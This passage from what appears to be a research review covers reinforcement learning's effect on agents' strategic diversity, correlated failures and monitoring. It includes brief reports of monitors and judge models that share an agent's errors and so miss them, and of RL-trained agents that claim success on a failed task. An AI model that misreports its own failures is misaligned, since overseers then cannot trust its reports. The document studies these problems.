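The best-known challenge to the idea of collapse comes from tests on mathematics problems, without tools or users. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published models under uniform conditions because many reported gains had depended on the random seed, the prompt format or even the hardware. It then checked whether trained models solved fewer problems than their predecessors when every model had several attempts at each problem.

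Three of the models they compared had gone through RL. The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved on three competition tests, first with one attempt and then with ten:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.5, then +1.5 | −1.0, then +1.4 | −0.9, then +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0, then +0.2 | +4.4, then +2.2 | +6.1, then −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5, then −3.6 | +0.8, then +1.2 | +6.3, then +0.2 |

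With ten attempts, the trained model did better in seven of the nine comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent collapse, and that results with several attempts got worse only where results with one attempt also did. Two of their own results contradict the second claim. DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 and II-Thought on AIME 2024 both improved with one attempt and got worse with ten, the pattern usually called diversity collapse.

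These declines are still weak evidence of collapse because the AIME tests have 30 problems each and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single problem is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. The paper's finding of no *consistent* collapse is fair, but its claim that ordinary sampling captures all of a model's valid lines of reasoning goes well beyond this evidence. A model can solve more problems in repeated attempts while using fewer approaches, as the small model that Lee and colleagues trained did.

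Open-RS3 is also a poor test, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over its predecessor, and a model that training barely changed has had little opportunity to lose variety. DeepScaleR improved most reliably, and its average lead over its predecessor fell from 6.5 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. A lead can shrink without any loss of variety, since both models solve most of the problems within their reach given enough attempts.

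### Agents that learned to ask

RL can also strengthen a habit that other training runs have weakened. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that need changing and to answer research questions by searching documents. They rewrote most of the requests to leave out details, which a simulated user could supply if the agent asked.

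The reward combined success at the task with two scores for the conversation. The first score added 0.05 if every question was easy for the user to answer. It subtracted 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would make the user do extra work. The second score depended on whether the agent respected the user's stated preferences, such as asking questions only at the start.

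After training, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of vague requests in the programming task, up from 50%, and on 85% in the research task, up from 51%. It still rarely asked questions on precise requests. This change partly carried over to work with real people. In a study where 33 programmers worked with anonymised agents, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of them. Some complained that the questions were generic or excessive.

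When the same model was trained only on task success, it scored about as well at locating code, 56.8 against 56.3 with the full reward. But in the programming conversations where it asked any questions, it respected the user's preferences 57% of the time, down from 69% before training. In the research task, the figure fell from 65% to 48%. One preference was for messages in JSON, a structured data format. Training without a reward for respecting preferences cut compliance with it from almost 100% to about 30%. Other formats are unacceptable to a user who wants JSON, so this drop is a loss of an acceptable way of working, which the task score would not show.

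Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested whether RL can improve the questions an assistant asks. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description. With a patient user, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask anything, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses.

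This is weaker evidence that RL teaches an agent *when* to ask, because the number of questions was fixed during training. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide when to stop, they usually stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 points. Neither group counted how many different ways of asking their agents used. Still, the two studies together show that RL doesn't inevitably drive agents to act without asking.

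### Whether SFT did the narrowing first

Some of the disagreement may come from blaming RL for losses that happened earlier. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this account, since SFT cut the number of query sequences by almost two-thirds and RL did not cut it at all. The SFT examples help to explain the drop. All 200 followed a template in which the agent searched for the exact titles of the two right paragraphs, and a model that learns to copy one plan will naturally stop using others.

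SFT on more varied examples can cause a smaller loss of diversity. The Olmo 3 branch with broader training data lost less diversity of meaning at SFT than the branch trained on written reasoning, and the models that skipped SFT kept nearly all of theirs. None of those tasks involved agents, but the search agent, which also skipped SFT on example searches, fits the same pattern.

This order of training also matters for interpreting the mathematics results. All three RL-trained models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison started from a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. If that imitation had already removed most of the variety, RL would have had little left to remove.

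Variety lost before RL cannot explain every result, because the loss of zooming in Kim and colleagues' agent and the fall in PCMD on ModeBench both occurred during RL. The search-agent experiment never applied RL to the SFT copy, so it can't show how RL affects variety after SFT. Most developers train agents with SFT and then RL, and RL might have a different effect when one plan already dominates.

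### Training on problems the model can already solve

RL may also do no harm at first but reduce variety if training goes on too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the same problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 72%.

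On two harder tests, the remaining 15 passes changed the average results as follows:

| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with 1 attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Solved within 256 attempts | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Three-quarters of the training therefore bought 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy and cost 4.6 points of what the model could solve with many attempts.

The proposed explanation starts from how little a solved problem can add to the second row. Since pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem with success rate $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises it at the rate

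$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With 256 attempts, the rate is 256 for a problem the model never solves and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for a problem it solves one time in eight. Further training on the second problem can't noticeably improve the model's chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Chen and colleagues call such updates *overtraining*. By this standard, most updates are overtraining from the first pass onwards, because most involve problems with at least one success in eight attempts.

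The calculation slightly overstates the case. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it has about an 8% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts and only a 92% chance of solving it within 256, so training on that problem can still help.

The calculation also explains why training on solved problems doesn't help, but it doesn't show that such training does harm. To test for harm, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult tests, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training on problems with higher success rates produced progressively larger declines. They also found that ordinary RL made some previously unsolved problems solvable but left a larger number of previously solvable problems unsolved, so the total can fall even when a model gains the ability to solve new problems.

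If the same holds for agents, it would help explain why the search agent did not decline. Its success rate on training problems levelled off at roughly 33% to 50%, so it was far from mastering them. The DIVE training also started with tasks that the agent had solved in only one to five of eight attempts. Kim and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well. Their agent stopped zooming within 80 training steps, while its accuracy on new questions was still improving, so training past the point of usefulness does not explain the change.

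### One habit everywhere, or a choice for each task

An agent can lose variety within each task because it has learned which strategy suits which task. Sun and colleagues' agent is an example. Suppose that before training it had a 50% chance of asking on each vague programming request. If we count only whether it asked, and assume that both asking and not asking can succeed, its PCMD would have been 0.50. After training it always asked, so its PCMD would be zero. In the research task, an 85% chance of asking on each vague request would give a PCMD of 0.26, about half the starting value.

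By that measure the agent narrowed sharply, even though it preserved a useful strategy. It became more predictable on any one request, and its behaviour came to depend more on what the request left out. The calculation assumes that the untrained agent was equally likely to ask or not on every request. If it had always asked on half of the vague requests and never on the rest, it would have had no variety within a task to lose.

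Bao and colleagues' refund agent also became more predictable, but it usually went ahead even when the customer's "yes" was lost. A researcher who measured only consistency could easily have rated the two agents the same. To tell them apart, a researcher can change one relevant detail of a task and check whether the agent changes its strategy. Sun and colleagues did this by presenting requests in vague and precise versions.

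The increase in tool-use patterns in DIVE may be the same kind of learning. A question about a drug's chemical relatives needs different tools from one about a fund's holdings, so an agent that improves at both will produce more patterns across a batch. It would take repeated runs of the same tasks to find out whether the agent also keeps two good ways of answering each question. For an operator, matching the strategy to the task helps with ordinary work, while a second strategy for the same task is useful mainly when the first one fails.

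### How varied the training tasks are

Agents can learn to choose between strategies only if their training includes situations that call for different ones. Sun and colleagues trained on both vague and precise requests, with 12 vague versions for every precise one. Bao and colleagues' agent had no such contrast to learn from, because its customers always answered.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on a broad range of tasks helps, though their study concerns SFT and measures performance rather than variety. They compared an agent trained on 12,000 examples from four specialist domains with one trained on 48,000 examples that used only web search and browsing. The agent with the smaller, broader set did better on nine of ten outside tests and tied on the tenth. On tasks with hospital records, for example, it scored 47.6%, compared with 29.7% for the other agent.

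They also argue that RL adds more when the training tasks are more diverse, since it raised the average score by 4.6 points with one domain and 5.6 with four. But the gain with two domains was only 3.5 points, so there is no steady trend. The number of training tasks also increased with the number of domains, so the larger gain with four could reflect more data.

Broad training could plausibly prevent narrowing, but the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways. None of these studies varied only the breadth of the RL tasks and then counted strategies within each task. More data alone may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues' image agent stopped using its tool on both the smaller and the larger of their datasets.

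### Where the results still conflict

Differences in tasks, rewards and the number of attempts explain several of the apparent contradictions. The search agent kept searching because it had no other way to get the answers, whereas the image agent could do without its zoom tool. The agents that learned to ask earned more reward when the answers helped them, while the refund agent earned nothing extra for asking again. The two sets of mathematics results are also compatible, because Hochlehnert and colleagues gave each model at most ten attempts, and the losses Chen and colleagues found were in the number of problems solved within 256 attempts.

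The results with many attempts are harder to reconcile. Zhai and colleagues found that RL helped the search agent most when it had 64 attempts, while continued RL on mathematics reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. They attribute the difference to the tasks, because a search agent can combine steps in ways that a model answering from memory cannot. The difference could equally come from how long training continued after the model had done most of its learning. It could also be chance, since the search agent's net gain was only four questions out of 100.

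It is also unclear why some agents keep optional tools and others drop them. An entropy loss may have preserved varied tool use in DIVE, but Kim and colleagues' agent dropped its zoom tool despite an entropy bonus. The breadth of the tasks might explain the difference, or the DIVE agent may have had fewer optional tools.

Some of the apparent conflict between ModeBench and these more favourable results comes from differences in what was measured. ModeBench counts only correct answers, compares answers to the same problem and measures them from the start of RL. None of the studies that found variety preserved did all three, so none shows that RL leaves an agent with several equally good strategies for the same task. But ModeBench has no tools, users or sequences of actions, so agents may not lose variety to the same extent.

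## Whether uniform behaviour makes failures more correlated

*Correlated failures* are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. Uniform behaviour makes an agent's failures more correlated to the extent that the strategies it lost would have failed on different occasions from the one it kept. Researchers have measured correlated failures in ordinary computer programs and in language models that answer single questions, but there is very little evidence from agents.

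### A fleet with one strategy

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a refund agent that has two acceptable strategies. Strategy A works out the details from the order records, and strategy B asks the customer. Each fails on 10% of days, for unrelated reasons. Strategy A fails when the order records are out of date, and strategy B fails when the messaging system loses customers' replies. A failure affects every copy that uses that strategy that day.

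| | Every copy uses A | Half use A, half use B |
|---|---|---|
| No copy fails | 90% of days | 81% of days |
| Half the copies fail | never | 18% of days |
| Every copy fails | 10% of days | 1% of days |
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |

Mixing the strategies leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes a total failure a tenth as likely. This doesn't matter to a company that loses the same amount on every failed refund, but it does matter if the company's staff can process 500 refunds by hand in a day but not 1,000.

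Variety can also lower the average failure rate if the agent tries again. B fails on only 10% of the days when A fails, so an agent that switches to B after A fails is left with failures on 1% of days. Repeating A on the same day doesn't help. The agent has to notice the failure and still be able to use B, but it gets the full benefit even if it always starts with A.

For a fleet without retries, the effect of narrowing depends on two quantities. Let $D$ be the chance that two runs use different strategies, which is what PCMD measures among successful runs, and let $r$ be the correlation between the failures of A and the failures of B. If the strategies fail equally often, the correlation between the failures of two runs on the same day is

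$$1 - D(1 - r)$$

In the example, $r$ is 0, so the correlation is 0.5 with an even split and 1 when every copy uses A. If RL shifted an even split to 90:10, $D$ would fall from 0.50 to 0.18 and the correlation would rise from 0.50 to 0.82. But if $r$ were 0.9, the same shift would raise the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.98.

### When a second strategy adds little

Two strategies can look different and still fail for the same reason. In the refund conversation described earlier, the agent asked the customer and still chose a card that the policy ruled out. An agent that relied only on the records could have misread the same rule.

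Suppose a payment outage stops both strategies on 8% of days, and separate faults bring each strategy's failure rate up to 10%. With an even split, the whole fleet would fail on about 8% of days rather than 1%. Switching to B when A fails would lower the failure rate only from 10% to about 8%.

One strategy may also be safer than another. Suppose a fleet is split evenly between strategy A, which fails on 2% of days, and strategy B, which independently fails on 10%. Moving the whole fleet to A cuts the average failure rate from 6% to 2%, but raises the share of days on which every copy fails from 0.2% to 2%. Most operators would probably accept that trade and keep B as a backup. If A fails only on days when B would also have failed, B is useless even as a backup, and training that removes it does no harm.

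The argument therefore depends on whether different ways of doing a task really fail for different reasons.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this question decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method is most valuable when the versions fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and treated a large disagreement between them as an alarm, an idea also used in monitoring agents.

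Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

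About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer who had to check whether three points lie on a straight line forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Two programs that used different algorithms both contained this mistake. It made one fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

A common misunderstanding does not always lead to simultaneous failures. Four versions shared another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

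Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment covered one small program, and its original conclusion was fairly modest. Several versions might still be better than one, but calculations that assume the versions fail independently will overstate the benefit. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

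Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most failures came from one geometric error. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. Agents from different companies made this error in all three languages, and some of their programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

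Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took a majority vote. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Variety therefore reduced failures even though they were strongly correlated, but discarding the worst program would have achieved most of the same improvement.

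These experiments compare programs by different authors, so they are only an analogy for one agent with two strategies. If anything, one model's strategies should fail in more similar ways, because the same network reads the policy whichever strategy it uses.

### Repeated runs of one model

For customer-service agents, *τ-bench* introduced a measure of whether repeated runs all succeed. *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is

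$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, writes the underlying quantity as $\theta^k$, where $\theta$ is the success rate on the task. Putting the observed rate into that formula gives too high a figure on average. With 18 successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass^8 of 0.43, while the estimate above gives 0.35.

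pass^k is easily mistaken for a measure of protection against correlated failure. Consider two agents that both succeed in 90% of their runs:

| | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a given average success rate, pass^k (the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task) rises as failures concentrate on the same tasks. An agent that fails on the same tasks in every run therefore has a much higher pass^k than one with the same average success rate whose failures vary between runs. A customer may well prefer the more predictable agent, but retrying a task it has failed will never help. Narrowing an agent's range of strategies can therefore improve its pass^k while making retries less useful.

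Both measures also leave out the bad days in the fleet example. In τ-bench, repeated runs of a task have the same database and the same instructions for the simulated customer, and only the sampled messages differ, so no run meets an outage that the others avoid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. A benchmark can meet this assumption by resetting its database between runs, but it fails once a shop's agent has refunded the wrong card, so pass@k may overstate how much a second attempt helps.

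Evidence on how much of a model's error all its runs share comes from estimation questions, which involve no tools or users. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten and split the error of run $k$ on question $j$ into three parts:

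$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the additional error that all its runs share on that question, and $u_{jk}$ is the variation of a single run. If $\rho$ is the share of the error variance that comes from $c_j$, then $N$ runs are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the median model $\rho$ was 0.906, which makes 30 runs worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased and independent on each question, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

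The runs varied around the same wrong answer on a question, but they did not influence one another. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on that question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between runs.

More variation did not reliably reduce error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers of four models more than four times as spread out, but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. In a more direct test of strategy, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a five-model team a different template for breaking a question into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the six variants tested. In a smaller trial on one model, pushing its internal activations towards opposite methods, such as working from the top down or from the bottom up, changed the answers without detectably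 improving them.

These results suggest that $r$ may be high when a model lacks the knowledge a question needs, because no way of reasoning can supply a missing fact. An agent that can look the fact up may do better. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning.

*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that different reasoning leads to different failures. In groups of runs sampled for RL, a language model judged that runs with the same wrong answer mostly contained the same basic reasoning error, and that runs with different wrong answers contained different errors. This evidence does not show whether two strategies that both usually work would fail on different tasks.

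### Errors that different models share

An operator whose agent has only one strategy might try to restore variety by adding agents built on other models. This works only if those models make different mistakes, but they often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another, with 349 models and up to nine wrong options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher among models from the same company. It was also higher among more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies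 and, where known, shared designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement means little. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

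where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rose with capability. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. That hints that later training adds to the likeness, but the comparison doesn't isolate RL.

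Both studies calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, so a single especially popular wrong option will make models look alike even if they have nothing else in common. The cause of the shared errors makes no practical difference to an operator who relies on several models to catch one another's mistakes, but it does matter for deciding whether training made the models alike.

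In forecasting, the reported correlation is higher still. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

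The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors overstates how similar their forecasts are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. The models' shared bias is more telling. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that bias.

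In the estimation study, models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlate. After removing this trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question.

Tieman and Markou (2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*) tested whether differences in what models write predict differences in how they fail. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the distance between responses by how well pairs compress together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, and removed the part of this distance that came only from how often each character appeared. On ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models further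 apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often. The score for shared wrong answers, corrected for chance and for tempting options, fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant.

This is the most direct evidence that varied output is linked to less correlated failure, but the link is weak. After controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, or about 5% of the variation in ranks. The type of variety also mattered. Differences in the meaning of responses did not predict different failures on their own, and the uncorrected compression distance was weakly associated with *more* shared failure. The study compares different models rather than runs of one model, and does not cover agents' actions.

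Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms were filling the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good screening would also exclude them everywhere. But when models share judgements, a qualified person whom one model underrates has fewer independent chances of an interview than there are firms.

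### Judges that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good judges resemble good models, but Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

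Kim, Garg and colleagues tested a model as a judge by using its own answers as the answer key. It passed a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Similarly, a monitor that misreads a refund policy in the same way as the agent will approve a refund to the wrong card. Both studies cover questions with definite answers, so they do not measure how often a monitor would miss a shared error when it can compare the agent's actions with an order record.

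### Each model can have its own habit

Models can each lose variety without becoming alike. The models tested on ModeBench settled on different correct answers, and in further results a mix of two models covered more solutions than a single model.

d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight responses to each of 1,920 problems from seven frontier models, all of them individually uniform, and compared these with mixed sets of four responses from one model and four from another. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixed set contained more distinct correct solutions than the average of the two unmixed sets, by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. In ten of the 21 pairs, it also did better than both.

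Their result concerns successes, though, while the multiple-choice studies concern failures. Models that tend to produce different correct colourings of a map can still get the same trick question wrong. In the estimation study, where errors can be compared directly, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average of the teams built from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy and hardly at all on the correlation between their errors.

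Repeating RL on the same base model may not produce independent failures either. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares the gains on individual problems across separate RL runs. For one base model, it attributes 45% of the variation in a single run's gains to effects that all runs share, and for another, 87%. Separately trained copies tend to learn to solve the same problems, so they probably keep failing on many of the same ones.

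Other behaviours vary much more between training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that whether a model discloses its own failure can be far less consistent across RL runs than its ability to do the task. Two agents from separate runs of the same training could therefore fail on the same refund, with one reporting the problem and the other claiming success. A penalty for departing from a reference model, applied only to failed responses, made disclosure more consistent on two reasoning tasks.

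### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured both strategic variety and correlated failure in the same agent before and after RL. The claim that narrowing makes an agent's failures more correlated is therefore an inference from evidence that RL often narrows behaviour and an assumption that the lost strategies would have failed at different times. The work on programs and estimation gives reason to doubt that assumption.

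Apart from Fu and colleagues' disruption test, covered under training for variety, the nearest evidence comes from another ModeBench experiment. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared models trained by ordinary RL with models that also kept practising one stored example of every correct solution they had found, which preserved more variety. They then removed an option from each problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four previously correct responses still worked. The more varied models were more likely to have a working answer left than models trained by one ordinary RL method, by 20 percentage points in graph colouring, 10 in meal planning, 10 in an arithmetic game and 8 in Python, but only 0.1 in linear equations. With a second RL method, the gains were smaller, and almost zero in the arithmetic game.

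The additional practice changed the models in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The experiment considered only withdrawals that broke at least one known solution and left at least one intact. It therefore shows that variety helps when a fault affects some solutions and spares others, which means a low $r$ in the formula for the fleet. The experiment could not test whether refund agents usually face faults of that kind or faults more like a payment outage, which stops every strategy at once.

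## Whether uniform behaviour is easier to monitor

Correlated failures do less damage if someone notices them early. An agent that always works the same way needs less testing, its unusual runs stand out, and developers can reproduce its mistakes. But a mistake that is part of its usual routine looks normal, and running the agent again gives the same wrong result. No published study appears to have tested the same monitor on versions of one agent that use few and many strategies, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

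### How many test runs a strategy needs

Suppose a tester runs an agent $n$ times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent uses four strategies equally often, getting the same assurance about each one takes about 1,200 runs.

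The extra 900 runs are worth doing only if the mix of strategies might change. After 300 clean runs, the four-strategy agent's overall failure rate is also below about 1%, as long as it keeps using the strategies in the same proportions. But each strategy has had only about 75 runs, so its own failure rate could be as high as 3.9%. If a change to the shop's software led the agent to use the worst of the four every time, it could fail four times as often as the tester had promised.

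Training that moves an agent from four strategies to one therefore saves a lot of testing, provided the other three have really gone. A strategy that survives in a few runs is very hard to test:

| Share of runs that use the strategy | Expected uses in 300 runs | Chance it never appears | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures in the expected uses | Runs needed to see it 300 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
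| 100% | 300 | 0% | 1% | 300 |
| 25% | 75 | almost 0% | 3.9% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | no limit | 300,000 |

Suppose a refund agent uses one strategy in 1% of its runs, that strategy fails 40% of the time, and its other strategies never fail. The overall failure rate is 0.4%, so 300 test runs have a 30% chance of showing no failures. A change in settings after testing can then make the strategy more common. If the choice of strategy depends on a single token, as in the earlier temperature example, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increases the strategy's share from 1% to 14% and the overall failure rate to 5.5%.

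A tester can avoid the 30,000 runs by telling the agent which strategy to follow, as Tong and colleagues did during training. Three hundred instructed runs would test the rare strategy as thoroughly as the common one. But an agent may carry out a strategy differently when told to use it.

Rare situations cause the same difficulty, and narrowing does not help with them. If 1% of orders involve a gift card and the agent mishandles all of them, there is again a 5% chance that a random sample of 300 orders includes no gift card orders.

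### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured how similarly agents behave when they repeat a task. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness and leaves only small variations from the hardware and software.

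Their score for consistent outcomes is 1 when no task has mixed results, and falls as results become more mixed. If the agent succeeds in a share $s_t$ of its runs on task $t$, the score over $T$ tasks can be written as

$$1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} s_t(1-s_t)$$

A task adds the most to the score when the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and nothing when the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores the maximum of 1. A high score therefore means that a tester can predict whether another run of a task will succeed or fail.

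Consistency scores were low for all 15 models and improved little over two years of new releases. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models know more ways to solve a task, but they did not count strategies or compare any model before and after RL.

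*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a steadier order of actions. Across 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tool-calling tasks, agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs. The order may have been steadier because the tasks did not include long jobs such as coding or web browsing. Agents that kept to the same sequence of tools succeeded more often, while variation in the inputs was not significantly linked to success.

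That last result would be a poor guide to monitoring refunds. An agent specifies which card receives the money when it calls the refund tool. A monitor that records only which tools the agent called, and in what order, can't distinguish a correct refund from one sent to the wrong card.

An agent can also behave consistently on each task but change its strategy from one task to the next, as *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds. A tester who has watched an agent confirm the same refund 300 times has therefore learned little about whether it will confirm an exchange.

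### Fingerprinting an agent's strategies

If an agent has stable habits, a developer can profile them and compare later runs with the profile. Mehtiyev and Assunção did something close to this for coding agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026). They turned 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents into strings, using an alphabet of 13 symbols. Each symbol combines an action with its result, so an edit that works gets a different symbol from one that causes a syntax error. Every agent attempted the same 500 software repairs, apart from a few runs lost to technical faults.

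Agents that read the surrounding code before editing, and tested more afterwards, succeeded more often. These habits were characteristic of each agent and changed little with task difficulty. That is encouraging for profiling agents, but the data contain only one attempt per agent at each task, so they can't show how much an agent's approach varies when it repeats a task.

A monitor that only counts actions can miss large differences between runs. In one repair, an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one built on GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The GPT-4 agent edited the file repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Earlier studies had linked long trajectories with failure, but Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the link reversed when they compared agents on the same task.

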